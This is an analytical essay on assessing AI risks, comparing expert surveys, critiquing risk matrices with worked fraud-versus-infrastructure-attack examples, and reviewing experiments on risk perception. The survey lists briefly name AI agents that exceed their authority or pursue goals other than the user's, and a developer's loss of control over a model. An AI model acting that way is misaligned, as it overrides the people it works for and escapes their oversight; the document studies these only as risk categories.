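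MIT FutureTech also charts each risk by the combined probability of substantial, severe and catastrophic harm. This measure has the same problem as the likelihood score, since it is already 100% for the discrimination expert's answer.

The 24 categories come from the MIT AI Risk Repository, a database of 1,725 risks from 74 earlier lists. *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the repository team's summary of the Delphi study, calls discrimination, loss of privacy and fraud "familiar", and overreliance, dangerous capabilities and AI systems with unintended goals "emerging". The database has no code for this difference. Its "timing" code records whether a risk arises before or after an AI system is deployed, so a recruitment tool that already rejects qualified women and a biological weapon that someone may one day design with a chatbot would both count as "post-deployment".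 Separating ongoing harms from possible events in the repository would require going through the entries one by one.

Some categories contain both ongoing harms and possible future events. "Weapons and cyberattacks" covers everyday malware written with AI as well as biological and nuclear weapons. The panel's 21% chance of catastrophe applies to the whole category, and so do its severity estimates for outcomes short of catastrophe. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that such broad categories may hide important distinctions, but they used them because finer ones would have made an already long survey too burdensome.

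### One event or five years of harm

The Delphi question doesn't specify whether a level of harm refers to a single event or to the total over five years, and the experts read it both ways. One expert, commenting on false information, called $20 billion a year "catastrophic", apparently treating the $100 billion threshold as a total and dividing it by five. The comments on privacy and on the security of AI systems mention "frequent substantial incidents", which makes sense only if each incident has its own level.

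For fraud, rating a single event instead of the five-year total changes the score by two levels. The average AI-related loss reported to the FBI (about $40,000) is "minor", while five years of losses at the 2025 pace (about $4.5 billion) would be "severe". For a pandemic caused by an engineered pathogen, both readings give almost the same rating, because one event would account for nearly all the harm. The ambiguity therefore mostly affects ongoing harms, and an expert who thinks in single events will rate them too low relative to possible disasters.

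The researchers had a similar difficulty when they tested the scale on six experts. The scale first counted a financial loss of $10 billion or more as catastrophic, but estimates already put some current damage above that in a single year. Under that limit, experts would have had to rate some ongoing harms as almost certain catastrophes. The researchers raised the limit to $100 billion, so experts instead had to estimate how likely these harms were to reach the new threshold. The change also left a gap in the scale, because a harm that costs $10 billion a year, or $50 billion over five years, is too large for "severe" and too small for "catastrophic".

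Another expert asked what the harm should be compared with, and gave the example of a formula doctors use to estimate kidney function. Some versions overestimate it in certain groups, so those patients are less likely to get a transplant and more likely to die waiting for one. The formula might be responsible for hundreds of deaths a year, or for far fewer if the alternative is an expensive test that the same patients' insurance wouldn't cover. The same question applies to the FBI's fraud figures, but it rarely matters for a new kind of catastrophe, which by definition would not have happened otherwise.

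In the Australian study, the experts assessed five threats:

- AI agents that are unreliable, for example because they make things up
- AI agents that exceed their authority or pursue goals other than the user's
- misuse of open-weight models (models that anyone can download and modify)
- easier access to dangerous capabilities, such as building biological weapons
- a developer's loss of control over a model

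For each threat, they estimated the likelihood that it would cause at least "moderate" harm within five years, meaning more than nine deaths or more than $20 million in economic costs. They also estimated how severe the harm would be if it happened. Setting a minimum makes sense because unreliable agents are already doing some harm. But the result still depends on whether people count the combined cost of all errors or the cost of a single one. Over five years, $20 million is about 15 cents per Australian per year. The combined cost of all the errors AI agents make would almost certainly exceed that, but a single $20 million error may or may not happen.

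The Strategist gives the experts' likelihoods for two of the threats, 40–50% for access to dangerous capabilities and 10–20% for loss of control. If access to dangerous capabilities did cause harm, the experts expected 201 to 1,000 deaths or $2 billion to $20 billion in damage per year in Australia. The likelihood covers a five-year period but the harm is estimated per year, so the expected loss depends on when the harm begins. Harm that began in the first year and continued at the same rate would do about five times as much damage by the end of the period as harm that began in the last year.

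The study used the UK's national assessment as a benchmark because Australia has none of its own. It found loss of control comparable to a pandemic in likelihood and consequence. The likelihoods match, since 10–20% lies within the 5–25% that the UK gives "disease X", also over five years. Comparisons with deliberate attacks need more care because the UK assesses those over two years. For access to dangerous capabilities, a 40–50% chance over five years becomes 18–24% over two, assuming a constant rate. That moves it from the highest level of likelihood on the UK's scale to the second highest.

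### How far to trust the percentages

The Delphi panel gave 18 of the 24 AI risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030. By catastrophe, an expert could have meant a million deaths, a loss of $100 billion, or a worldwide collapse of democracy or privacy, though many readers will think only of the deaths. The researchers had told experts to use the highest level that applied to any kind of harm. Saeri and colleagues caution that different kinds of harm at the same level may not be equally bad. They suggest that lasting authoritarian rule may belong with 100 million deaths rather than one million.

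Saeri and colleagues also describe the percentages as a summary of what experts believe, not as verified frequencies, and they use 10% only as a reference point. Their panellists are specialists in AI risk, who as a group have no record of accurate forecasting. In earlier research on long-range forecasts, specialists often gave extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than people with such a record did. The panel may also have attracted people who worry more than their colleagues do. Forecasting tournaments have produced estimates of only 0.01% to 0.35% for an AI catastrophe by 2030, but they defined catastrophe much more strictly (about 800 million deaths), so the gap doesn't show how far the panel is off. Saeri and colleagues report that their results are within a factor of ten of those on forecasting platforms, which is some reassurance, although a factor of ten is the difference between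 a 2% risk and a 20% one.

The percentages also can't be added up. MIT Sloan reports the researchers' warning that the categories overlap and the scenarios may interact. The chance of at least one catastrophe in five years would be 85% or more if the 18 risks were independent, but it could be as low as 21.5%, the figure for dangerous capabilities alone, if they all described the same few disasters. The researchers didn't ask the experts about this combined chance, so the survey can't show where in that range their opinion lies.

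The panel's rankings also varied with the question. Besides collecting severity ratings, the researchers asked everyone which three risks most concerned them over the same five years. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, chosen by 26.8% of experts, and also ranked near the top for severity. But overreliance on AI, which includes emotional dependence on chatbots, came eighth for concern and only 20th for severity. Saeri and colleagues suggest that people may find some risks outside their own field especially vivid, or may care about things that the severity scale doesn't capture. The respondents also differed between the two questions, because experts could choose any risk as a concern but rated severity only in their own fields. Of the 272 experts, 111 claimed expertise in overreliance. The United Nations, by contrast, told its respondents that they needed no specialised knowledge of any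 risk.

Assumptions about policy also change the ranking. Under "business as usual", experts gave dangerous capabilities the highest chance of catastrophe, at 21.5%. When they assumed that governments and companies would take pragmatic, cost-effective measures, they lowered it to 12%, level with environmental harm, which AI is already causing through the energy use of data centres. Saeri and colleagues kept the description of these measures short to avoid steering the answers, and they accept that experts may have pictured different policies. The drop may be more useful than either ranking to an official deciding how to spend money, because it roughly estimates what action could achieve.

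The Delphi panel gave AI systems that pursue their own goals about a 17% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 under business as usual. The Australian panel gave loss of control a 10–20% chance of causing more than nine deaths or $20 million in costs over almost the same period. Taken literally, these estimates are puzzling, because one panel considered a global catastrophe about as likely as the other considered a fairly small national accident. The definitions aren't identical, and the panels may simply have disagreed. People may also settle on something like 15% for any frightening and uncertain event without paying much attention to the severity threshold. Researchers could find out by asking one panel about both thresholds.

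## What the arithmetic shows when both kinds share one scale

Even if an official knew exactly how much AI-enabled fraud will cost and how likely an attack on infrastructure is, with no distortion from survey questions, scores from 1 to 5 could still rank the smaller risk higher.

### An invented example

In this invented example, AI-enabled fraud costs a country £400 million in the first year, and the annual cost grows by 20% a year, for a five-year total of £2.98 billion. An AI-assisted attack on infrastructure has a 2% chance of happening in any one year and would cost £50 billion. The chance of at least one attack over five years is 1 − 0.98⁵, or 9.6%. If we count at most one attack, the expected loss is £4.8 billion, about 1.6 times the loss from fraud.

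The official scores both risks with the bands below. The likelihood bands come from the UK government's AI toolkit, and the impact bands are invented to suit losses on a national scale.

| Score | Likelihood | Impact |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Under 5% | Under £1 million |
| 2 | 5–20% | £1 million to £100 million |
| 3 | 20–50% | £100 million to £1 billion |
| 4 | 50–80% | £1 billion to £10 billion |
| 5 | Over 80% | Over £10 billion |

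Multiplying the two numbers gives the attack a score of 10. The score for fraud depends on what "impact" means.

| Entry | What the impact score measures | Likelihood | Impact | Total score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud | One case, £20,000 | 5 | 1 | 5 |
| Fraud | One year, £400 million | 5 | 3 | 15 |
| Fraud | Five years, £2.98 billion | 5 | 4 | 20 |
| Attack | One attack, £50 billion | 2 | 5 | 10 |

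Fraud ranks below the attack if impact means the loss from one case, and above it if impact means losses over one year or five. Many registers leave this unspecified. Scoring one case gives the same ranking as expected loss only by luck, since fraud would still score 5 if it cost £100 billion a year in cases of £20,000. The five-year total is the most sensible measure because it matches the period used for the attack, but it gives fraud twice the attack's score even though the attack has the larger expected loss.

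People can dispute expected loss too. The attack is the larger risk only if its yearly chance is above about 1.2%, and nobody could estimate such a chance that precisely. But that dispute is about how attackers behave and how well defences work, whereas an official who changes fraud's score from 5 to 20 has learned nothing new about fraud.

### Why the order changes

When impact means the harm from one case, the cap on likelihood scores hides most of the difference in frequency. The country can expect almost 150,000 cases of fraud and about 0.1 attacks in five years, a ratio of roughly 1.5 million to one, but fraud scores 5 for likelihood and an attack scores 2.

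When impact means the five-year total, the coarse bands distort the comparison. Fraud is about ten times as likely as the attack, but its likelihood score is only two and a half times as high. The attack would cost about 17 times as much as the fraud, but its impact score is only a quarter higher. The bands lower the attack's score relative to the fraud's because they shrink the difference in impact far more than the difference in likelihood.

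The top impact band also has no upper limit, so an attack costing £500 billion would still score 10. JPT's *Inherent Flaws in Risk Matrices May Preclude Them From Being Best Practices* (2014), which summarizes research by Philip Thomas, Reidar Bratvold and J. Eric Bickel, gives a real example from the oil industry. On one typical scale, a loss of $20 million falls into the same category as a loss of $50 billion, roughly what BP lost in the Macondo blowout.

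When a register multiplies likelihood by impact, the ranking can depend on which way the scales are numbered. Krisper (2021), in *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales*, points out that the numbers are only labels for ranks. Nobody would multiply "high" by "moderate", but the calculation looks reasonable once the words become 4 and 3. Thomas, Bratvold and Bickel found that 5 of the 30 oil-industry papers they examined numbered their scales downwards, with 1 as the worst. This choice should make no difference, but it can reverse a ranking. For example, fraud might score 5 for likelihood and 3 for impact, and a possible event 4 for both. If 5 is the worst score, the event ranks first, by 16 to 15. If 1 is the worst, the same entries become 1 × 3 for fraud and 2 × 2 for the event, and fraud ranks first because the lower product is now the worse one.

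Mismatched units can have the same effect outside AI. Krisper describes a car safety standard in which engineers rate "exposure" to a hazard either by how often the situation arises or by the share of driving time it takes up. Each measure suits some hazards, but switching between them can change the rating completely.

Scores also depend on how finely the official divides the list. If the official splits fraud into ten equal types, each costs £298 million over five years and scores 15 instead of 20. If the attack is split equally between power, water, telecoms and transport, each version has a chance of about 2.5% and scores 5 instead of 10. Dividing an ongoing harm lowers its impact score, while dividing a possible event by target lowers its likelihood score. Adding the scores back together doesn't fix this, because there is no rule for how many small risks make a large one.

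Leaving out the time horizon mostly affects the attack's score. Over one year, the attack has a 2% chance of happening and scores 5, while fraud scores 15 based on its annual losses. Yet the attack's expected loss for that year is £1 billion, two and a half times the losses from fraud.

### Cox's critique of risk matrices

The grid behind such scores is called a risk matrix. Each cell combines a likelihood level with an impact level, and its colour, often green, yellow or red, shows the priority. Cox (2008) analysed these grids mathematically in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* and found that a typical one could correctly and unambiguously compare fewer than 10% of randomly chosen pairs of hazards. It could also rate a smaller risk above a larger one.

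One of Cox's examples, which Krisper retells, resembles the problem with fraud. One machine spills an ounce of fuel five times an hour, and another leaks ten pounds once a week. An American military standard arguably gives both the highest frequency rating. It then rates the small spill negligible in severity and medium overall, and the larger leak high overall. But the small spills add up to 52.5 pounds a week, more than five times as much as the larger leak.

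Better colouring can reduce such errors but can't remove them, as Eight to Late's *Cox’s risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009) explains. On a graph of probability against impact, all risks of equal size lie on a curve, because a higher impact can offset a lower probability. The cells have straight edges, so the curve cuts across them, and some risks in a "higher" cell are smaller than some in its "lower" neighbour.

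Cox therefore asked what a matrix could achieve at best, and proposed three conditions:

- every risk in a red cell is larger than every risk in a green one
- a small rise in probability and impact cannot move a risk straight from green to red
- as far as possible, risks of equal size get the same colour, at least at the red and green extremes

On a three-by-three or four-by-four grid with three colours, only one colouring meets all three of Cox's conditions. It makes the whole lowest likelihood row green, whatever the impact. In the example, that row includes a 4% chance of losing £1 trillion, an expected loss of £40 billion. Cox's conditions assume that impact has a maximum. If the top impact band is open-ended, no colour is safe for the cell with the lowest likelihood and highest impact, because green would include enormous risks and red would include a one-in-a-billion chance of losing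 £11 billion.

Cox's most serious finding is that a risk matrix can rank hazards less accurately than random guessing when frequent hazards tend to be mild and severe ones rare. Suppose frequency and severity both run from 0 to 1, the matrix splits each at 0.5, and every hazard's frequency is 0.75 minus its severity. A hazard with a frequency of 0.65 and a severity of 0.1 is high on one scale, so the matrix rates it medium, though the product of the two is only 0.065. A hazard with a frequency of 0.35 and a severity of 0.4 is low on both scales, so the matrix rates it low, though its product is 0.14. Every medium hazard on this line has a smaller product than every low one, so the matrix ranks all of these pairs incorrectly, while random guessing would get about half of them right.

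A register that puts everyday AI harms beside possible catastrophes is a list of this kind. The proof means that the usual defence of such a register, that a rough ranking is better than none, needs evidence. Whether a given register is worse than a coin toss depends on its bands and the risks in it.

### Replies to the critique

Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015), in *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?*, looked for the problem in real data. They built a matrix for 12 infections that donated blood can carry, using Canadian estimates of how common each was between 1987 and 1996 and criteria from Britain's National Health Service. The severe infections were much rarer than the mild ones (rank correlation −0.81), as Cox's argument requires.

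Every observed infection that the matrix rated medium had a higher product of frequency and severity than every infection it rated low. The researchers found an error only after they generated four extra data points from a curve fitted to the real ones. The matrix rated two of these points medium, although both had a lower product than a real infection it rated low.

The agreement is somewhat reassuring, but the test was mild. The researchers assigned the severities by judgement and used the same values in both the matrix and the calculation, which made agreement more likely. The smallest infection rated medium was about 13 times the size of the largest rated low, whereas fraud and the attack in the invented example differ by a factor of only 1.6. The low category covered a thousandfold range, so the matrix was little help in choosing among the infections in it.

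Levine (2012), in *Improving risk matrices*, proposed logarithmic axes, on which each step multiplies the size by a fixed amount, such as ten. These axes suit hazards that range from trivial to enormous, and they work for the example if the likelihood scale becomes a count of events with no upper limit. To the nearest power of ten, fraud is 10⁵ cases of £10⁴ each, and the attack is 10⁻¹ events of £10¹¹ each. Adding the powers gives 9 for fraud and 10 for the attack, the same ranking as expected loss gives. Rounding can make each total wrong by a factor of up to ten, so the official shouldn't rely heavily on a one-point gap. Still, the score no longer depends on whether someone describes fraud as cases or as a total.

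As a practical fix, Vatanpour and colleagues recommend a scheme for drinking water in Alberta. It multiplies numerical ratings and uses the product to place each risk on the grid, so the colours can't contradict the calculation, although the ratings may be wrong. *Warnings based on risk matrices* (2025) bases multi-level warnings on probabilistic forecasts of severity or impact, so that people can check the warnings against what happened. That would work well for fraud, which produces a result every year, but checking a 2% chance of an attack would take decades.

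Practitioners defend matrices on different grounds. Julian Talbot (2018), who writes about risk management, accepts that matrices can mislead but values them for getting people in a workshop to talk, which can matter more than the rating. In a reply to the critics, Talbot adds that studying a badly designed matrix without the information people put into it doesn't reflect real use. This defence has some merit, since a good facilitator would probably notice that fraud and the attack are measured in different units. But JPT reports that Thomas, Bratvold and Bickel found no published study showing that matrices improve decisions.

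### From size to priority

To decide what to spend money on first, the official needs to know how much harm each action would prevent. This is hard to judge from the scores, and even a perfect ranking of the risks by size would not be enough. If the government stopped fraud from growing, losses would stay at £400 million a year, saving £0.98 billion over five years. Halving the attack's yearly chance would save £2.35 billion.

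| Action | Saving over five years | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop fraud's growth | £0.98 billion | 20 | 20 |
| Cut the attack's yearly chance from 2% to 1% | £2.35 billion | 10 | 5 |
| If the attack's yearly chance were 4%, cut it to 2% | £4.43 billion | 10 | 10 |

The most valuable of the three actions leaves the score unchanged, because 18.5% and 9.6% are in the same band. A manager who gets credit for lowering scores would choose the second action instead.

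The cost of reducing each risk and the chance of success could reverse the order again. Suppose an effort to halve the attack's likelihood costs £2 billion and has a 50% chance of working. The average saving is about £1.2 billion, less than the cost. If £200 million would stop fraud's growth with 90% certainty, the average saving is £880 million, more than four times the cost, so the money is better spent on the smaller risk. This is why Cox concluded that the categories of a matrix can't be the basis for allocating resources. Ball and Watt agree in *Further Thoughts on the Utility of Risk Matrices* (2013) that a sound allocation depends on far more than likelihood and consequence.

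A low score can also mislead because it can reflect protection already in place. Among the blood infections, HIV scored only about a nine-hundredth as much on frequency times severity as Epstein–Barr virus, which is extremely common in donors and usually mild. Vatanpour and colleagues think the list contained no high risks because blood services had concentrated on reducing them. HIV's low score therefore doesn't justify ending screening, which would raise the score.

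Expected loss also doesn't show how much the loss could vary. Fraud costs the country about £3 billion whatever happens, whereas the attack has a nine in ten chance of costing nothing and a one in ten chance of costing £50 billion. A government may reasonably pay more than £4.8 billion to avoid the attack, since a sudden loss of that size is harder to absorb. Insurers use loss curves to show the whole range of possible losses.

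### Shared lists that do no damage, and harms that disappear

Much of this is harmless if nobody sorts the list. A department can still use the register to keep track of both fraud and attacks, give each an owner and record what the owner plans to do. If fraud and the attack have separate budgets, the comparison between 20 and 10 may never affect a decision. Sorting is also safe when the sizes are very different and the units match, as with the blood infections. Ongoing harms and possible events can share a table if every entry has an expected loss over the same five years and readers can see how uncertain each figure is.

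The opposite mistake is to leave out a harm because it is familiar. Everyone in the example knows about fraud, so an official might reserve the register for new threats. That would omit 38% of the two risks' combined expected loss. A subtler version of this mistake is to count only the £0.98 billion of growth and treat the other £2 billion as normal.

The impact table in the UK government's AI toolkit could encourage this. It rates some impacts by how much they change instead of how large they are, so a rise in complaints of under 1% is "negligible" and a rise of over 8% is "catastrophic". If a team compares each year with the one before, an AI system that produces 10,000 justified complaints every year is rated negligible from its second year onwards, while a system whose complaints rise from 10 to 11 is rated catastrophic.

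### When ongoing harms lead to a catastrophe

There is a serious objection to treating fraud and the attack as independent, as all the calculations so far do. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) distinguishes two ways AI could cause human extinction or an unrecoverable collapse. A *decisive* risk is an abrupt, large-scale event, usually caused by a superintelligent system. An *accumulative* risk is a build-up of smaller disruptions that gradually weaken society until some trigger causes a collapse it can't recover from. In a register's terms, an accumulative risk is a set of ongoing harms that cross a threshold and then make a contingent event far worse.

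Kasirzadeh illustrates this with a scenario set in 2040. By then, fake media have damaged public debate, criminals can attack infrastructure through networks of insecure household devices, surveillance has eroded trust, and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of pre-2025 jobs. An AI-driven cyberattack then cuts power on three continents. Already unstable markets crash, riots break out among people who no longer trust official information, and governments busy with their own crises can't coordinate a response. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars. The blackout alone would have been a disaster, but in this scenario the earlier harms make it irreversible.

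Critics could object that civilisations have collapsed before without humanity dying out. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is much more tightly connected, and gives COVID-19 as an example of a local crisis that became global. The pandemic shows that harm can spread quickly, but it is weaker evidence that the world can't recover, since economies and supply chains largely did.

Kasirzadeh also considers the objection that such a process is too complex to track, and accepts that it is complex but argues that a network of monitoring bodies could look for early warnings. That seems right as a research programme, but Kasirzadeh deliberately leaves open where the critical thresholds are, so an official can't yet score the risk. Smaller harms also may not always weaken society. Frequent fraud may lead banks to improve their checks, and a small attack on a water company may persuade others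 to fix the same flaw before a larger attack. Researchers would have to measure whether a particular harm weakens defences or strengthens them.

The scenario does make a good case against keeping separate lists with no cross-references. Kasirzadeh calls this the "risk fragmentation problem", in which one group assesses bias and disinformation, another assesses catastrophes, and harms build up unnoticed between them. The UK government partly avoids this in its national register by asking departments how chronic risks make each emergency worse. But a register with separate rows for disinformation and a blackout can't show that disinformation would hinder recovery from the blackout.

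### Putting the links into numbers

Probabilistic risk assessment is one way to include such links. Analysts break a disaster into steps, estimate the probability of each step given that the earlier ones have happened, and multiply these probabilities. The method became prominent during the Apollo programme, and nuclear engineers use it to find sequences of failures that could damage a reactor's core.

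In the invented example, the attack's 2% yearly chance might come from a chain like this:

- attackers make ten serious attempts a year
- 20% of the attempts get into a company's network
- 10% of those reach the systems that control equipment
- 10% of those cause a large and lasting outage

The product is 0.02 attacks a year, or a chance of about 2%. Suppose that the AI-written phishing messages that defraud customers also steal employees' passwords, and that the share of attempted break-ins that succeed grows by 20% a year, the same rate as fraud. The yearly chance of an attack rises from 2% to 4.1% by the fifth year. The chance over the five years becomes 14%, and the expected loss rises from £4.8 billion to £7.02 billion.

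This changes the comparison between the two policies. Stopping the growth of phishing saves £3.19 billion, because it holds down both fraud and the attack's probability. Halving the attack's probability at every point saves £3.40 billion, so its lead has shrunk to £0.21 billion. But the £3.19 billion saving depends on the government acting on phishing, the shared cause. If banks instead stop fraud's growth by delaying suspicious payments, criminals still have the employees' passwords, and the saving is £0.98 billion as before.

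Researchers have started to build models of this kind for AI. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) estimates the probability of crossing a defined risk threshold with a Bayesian network, a diagram of linked variables in which the state of one changes the probabilities of others. One variable is the increase in AI-enabled phishing. It has four possible states and may depend on how available offensive AI tools are and how well current methods detect phishing. An ongoing harm can therefore enter the model as an amount rather than as an event that may or may not happen.

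*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), by Murray and colleagues, describes a general procedure for tracing the steps from an AI capability to a harm and estimating each one. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) applies this procedure to cyberattacks to estimate expected annual losses. Its models also estimate the losses if attackers had an AI system with top scores on the hacking tests used as indicators. This links the capability results in company reports to the estimates of harm that governments need.

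The connection is still rough. According to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), the researchers estimated how test scores affect each step by asking human experts and language models that simulated experts. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) notes that data on rare, expensive cyberattacks are scarce, partly because many companies don't disclose breaches and attackers don't report their failures. An error in one step also changes the final estimate proportionally. If 3% of intruders reach the control systems instead of 10%, the attack's estimated probability falls by 70%.

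*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) notes that engineers can divide a power grid into parts with known failure rates, but nobody can yet do this with a modern AI model, which may also fail in ways no analyst has anticipated. The paper compares such a model to a control system that could rewrite its own logic while running. Its method therefore has assessors estimate likelihood and severity only in broad bands, such as orders of magnitude, and record the evidence and assumptions behind each estimate. These bands are also coarse, but they are less misleading than a 1-to-5 score because a reader can see the size each one represents.

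Kasirzadeh's scenario is harder to model than the attack because it contains loops in which distrust worsens unrest and unrest creates more distrust. A simple chain of steps runs in one direction, so analysts would need to repeat it for successive years or use the feedback simulations that Kasirzadeh recommends.

Once a model links risks, it is easy to count a harm twice. In the linked example, growth in phishing adds £2.21 billion to the attack's expected loss. Someone responsible for fraud might add that amount to the fraud row because phishing causes it, even though the attack row already includes it. The register's total would then be £12.2 billion instead of £10 billion. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) separates direct effects of AI from "second-order" ones, such as political instability that follows mass unemployment. A register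 could easily count that instability three times, under unemployment, democracy and loss of trust.

A register can avoid this by recording each loss only in the row where the damage occurs and listing its causes in a separate column. The £2.21 billion then goes in the attack's row, with phishing listed as a cause. When officials judge a policy against phishing, they can add up its savings across both rows.

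## What experiments show about how people judge the two kinds

A register with sound arithmetic can still mislead if people misread its numbers, or if a frightening entry draws their attention away from a familiar one. Researchers have tested both possibilities by giving randomly chosen groups different versions of the same material. Most of these experiments were not about AI, so they are better evidence of which distortions are possible than of how large those distortions would be in an AI register.

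### Headlines about extinction

Critics of the debate about existential risk from AI often argue that it distracts people from harms already happening. Hoes and Gilardi tested this in three online experiments with 10,800 people, reported in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). They recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 3,000 people split evenly between Britain and the United States in May, and 4,800 Americans in June.

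Participants read five news headlines and their opening lines about existential risks, immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, or AI's benefits, depending on their group. A control group read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times to keep the tone similar. Participants then rated what AI was capable of causing, how likely various outcomes were within ten years, and how significant each would be if it occurred.

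The existential headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. The table shows their effect on ratings of immediate harms.

| Rating of immediate harms | First test | Repeat in June 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Capability (1 to 5) | +0.18 (February) | +0.12 |
| Likelihood (1 to 10) | +0.36 (May) | +0.07 |
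| Impact (1 to 10) | −0.42 (May) | +0.11 |

Five of the six changes are increases, but after a correction for the number of tests, only the first rise in capability is clearly more than chance. The fall in impact is borderline (adjusted *p* = 0.051) and did not recur in June, when the 95% confidence interval ran from roughly −0.2 to +0.4. Hoes and Gilardi concluded that there was no consistent evidence of distraction.

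This is good evidence about people who have just read a few headlines, but years of news coverage could have a different effect. The impact question has the same flaw as the United Nations survey, because it asks how significant misinformation would be "if it were to occur". Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) agree in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that present harms concern the public more. They tested messages on 1,063 people and argue that concern rises when the subject is jobs, relationships or mental health. Some of these researchers work for campaign groups, which have an interest in finding messages that mobilise people.

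The experiments don't show how officials allocate money or staff. Participants could give every risk a 10, but an agency can't use the hours a specialist spends on biological weapons to test hiring software. In a University of Zurich statement, Hoes said only that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of attention to present problems. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, likewise treats the experiments as evidence against a simple distraction effect in individuals, but not as settling the matter for institutions' agendas, funding and regulatory attention.

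The claim that talk of extinction diverts institutions from present harms depends on several steps. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) considers whether such talk caused the effects that critics attribute to it, such as more hype and investment, and whether those effects reduced work on present harms. ChatGPT's success is a simpler explanation for the investment. However, the paper accepts that technology executives who resist regulation and promote self-regulation could distract from current harms. Researchers could test the claim by examining institutions' budgets, staff lists and meeting agendas over several years.

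### Whether worry is limited

The distraction argument often relies on the idea that people have a limited pool of worry, so more concern about one danger leaves less for others. Timmons, Papadopoulos and Lunn (2024) designed the experiment in *Survey instructions bias perceptions of environmental health risks* to study survey wording, but it is also a useful test of this idea. They asked 800 adults in Ireland to rate seven environmental hazards, using instructions that differed by only a few words. One group's instructions mentioned electromagnetic fields (from phone masts, for example), another's mentioned carbon monoxide, and a control group's named no hazard.

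Naming electromagnetic fields in the instructions increased concern about them and barely affected ratings of the other hazards. Of the people given those instructions, 40% rated their chance of harmful exposure above the middle of the scale, compared with 28% of those whose instructions named carbon monoxide. Naming carbon monoxide, a more familiar hazard, lowered concern about the other hazards but did not increase concern about carbon monoxide itself.

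Total concern seems to have risen in one group and fallen in the other, which would not happen if people had a fixed amount of worry to divide among hazards. Timmons and colleagues suggest that people may have used the named hazard, carbon monoxide, as a reference point that made other dangers seem small. If the same happened with AI, a register introduced as a list of "fraud and other AI risks" could make readers worry less about loss of control, which is the reverse of the usual distraction argument. But the finding about the other hazards came from an exploratory analysis, and people don't have to imagine a future technology to judge the danger of carbon monoxide.

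The same participants also divided an imaginary €100 million among four hazards. Electromagnetic fields received 21.6% when the instructions named them and 18.6% in the control group. Naming them therefore moved about €3 million to a hazard for which the researchers say there is no scientific evidence of harm to health. The money came from the other hazards, even though people's concern about those had hardly changed. Because concern and spending can respond differently to the same wording, Hoes and Gilardi's ratings can't show how people would divide a budget.

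### How people read a risk matrix

*How People Understand Risk Matrices* (Sutherland, Recchia and colleagues, 2021) reports two experiments with 2,699 people, using quotas to match the UK population by age and sex. Participants saw flood risks called A and B, either on a grid with the National Risk Register's likelihood bands or in a short text. They then answered 18 questions comparing risks, such as which of two had become less likely by the larger amount.

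In the first experiment, people with the standard matrix averaged 7.6 correct answers and people with the text averaged 7.2, a difference that was not significant. People with a matrix whose cells grew with the size of the risk averaged 7.75. In the second experiment, half the participants saw levels labelled 1 to 5 and half saw 1, 5, 25, 125 and 625, though the researchers told everyone that each level was five times the one before. The average score was 7.6 with the first set of labels and 10.4 with the second, a difference of about 0.7 standard deviations (*f* = 0.41). Most of the gain remained when the researchers excluded questions that people could answer by reading the ratio off the labels.

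So people seem to forget that a 4 may be five times as large as a 3, even after reading the instructions. Scores from 1 to 5 already compress large differences in the calculation, and this result suggests that readers also underestimate these differences. However, the new labels suit only scales whose levels grow fivefold. With the bands from the earlier example of fraud and an infrastructure attack, multiplying the new labels would give fraud 25 times the attack's score instead of twice, even though the attack has the larger expected loss.

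Better understanding didn't change every decision either. When participants could reduce either a flood's likelihood or its impact by one level at the same cost, they chose impact about 55% of the time. Neither the labels nor the cell shapes changed that preference.

Colour may affect decisions more. *Can you use risk matrices to make rational decisions?*, a leaflet from the Winton Centre, a Cambridge research group, summarises experiments by Ruri Proto and colleagues in which people favoured actions that moved a risk from one colour to another. Highly numerate people showed this bias most, which is worrying because they are also likely to use matrices at work. The leaflet advises against colour when the aim is to inform rather than persuade, though it gives no sample or effect sizes for the experiments. In a coloured AI register, this bias would add to the incentive to choose policies that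 lower a score over policies that prevent more harm.

These experiments used anonymous floods, with only one or two on each grid. People associate fraud and loss of control with personal experience, news stories and fear, which could make the biases larger or smaller. Most participants were also new to matrices, and those who had used them before did comparatively well with the standard design.

### What readers take "likely" to mean

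Many registers describe likelihood in words. The UN's Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) assigns each term a probability range, with "very likely" meaning more than 90%. *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (Budescu, 2016) describes an experiment with almost 11,000 valid responses in 17 languages. Participants read eight sentences from IPCC reports and estimated the probability that the authors had in mind. In all 25 samples, their estimates were closer to 50% than the authors intended. According to Fordham University, Budescu's employer, the vast majority took "very likely" to mean around 70%.

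If people read AI risk registers the same way, they will underestimate the likelihood of near-certain harms and overestimate that of rare disasters, so the two will seem closer than they are.

In Budescu's experiment, one group could consult a table of definitions, while the other saw the numerical range beside each term. Printing the range improved understanding, and for the most extreme terms it doubled the share of correct readings. A table on another page helps much less because few people look at it. *Verbal probabilities* (Wintle, Fraser and colleagues, 2019) notes that readers in one of Budescu's surveys opened the table only one time in eight.

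Wintle and colleagues ran a similar test with 924 people, most of them Australian, using statements from US intelligence reports. They measured how far each reader's range for a term overlapped with the official one. The average overlap was 32% with no numbers and 66% with numbers in brackets. A linked table or a pop-up made little difference. *Facilitating sender-receiver agreement in communicated probabilities* (Mandel and Irwin, 2021) tested 1,202 people in the United States and Canada and found that numbers alone worked as well as words and numbers together.

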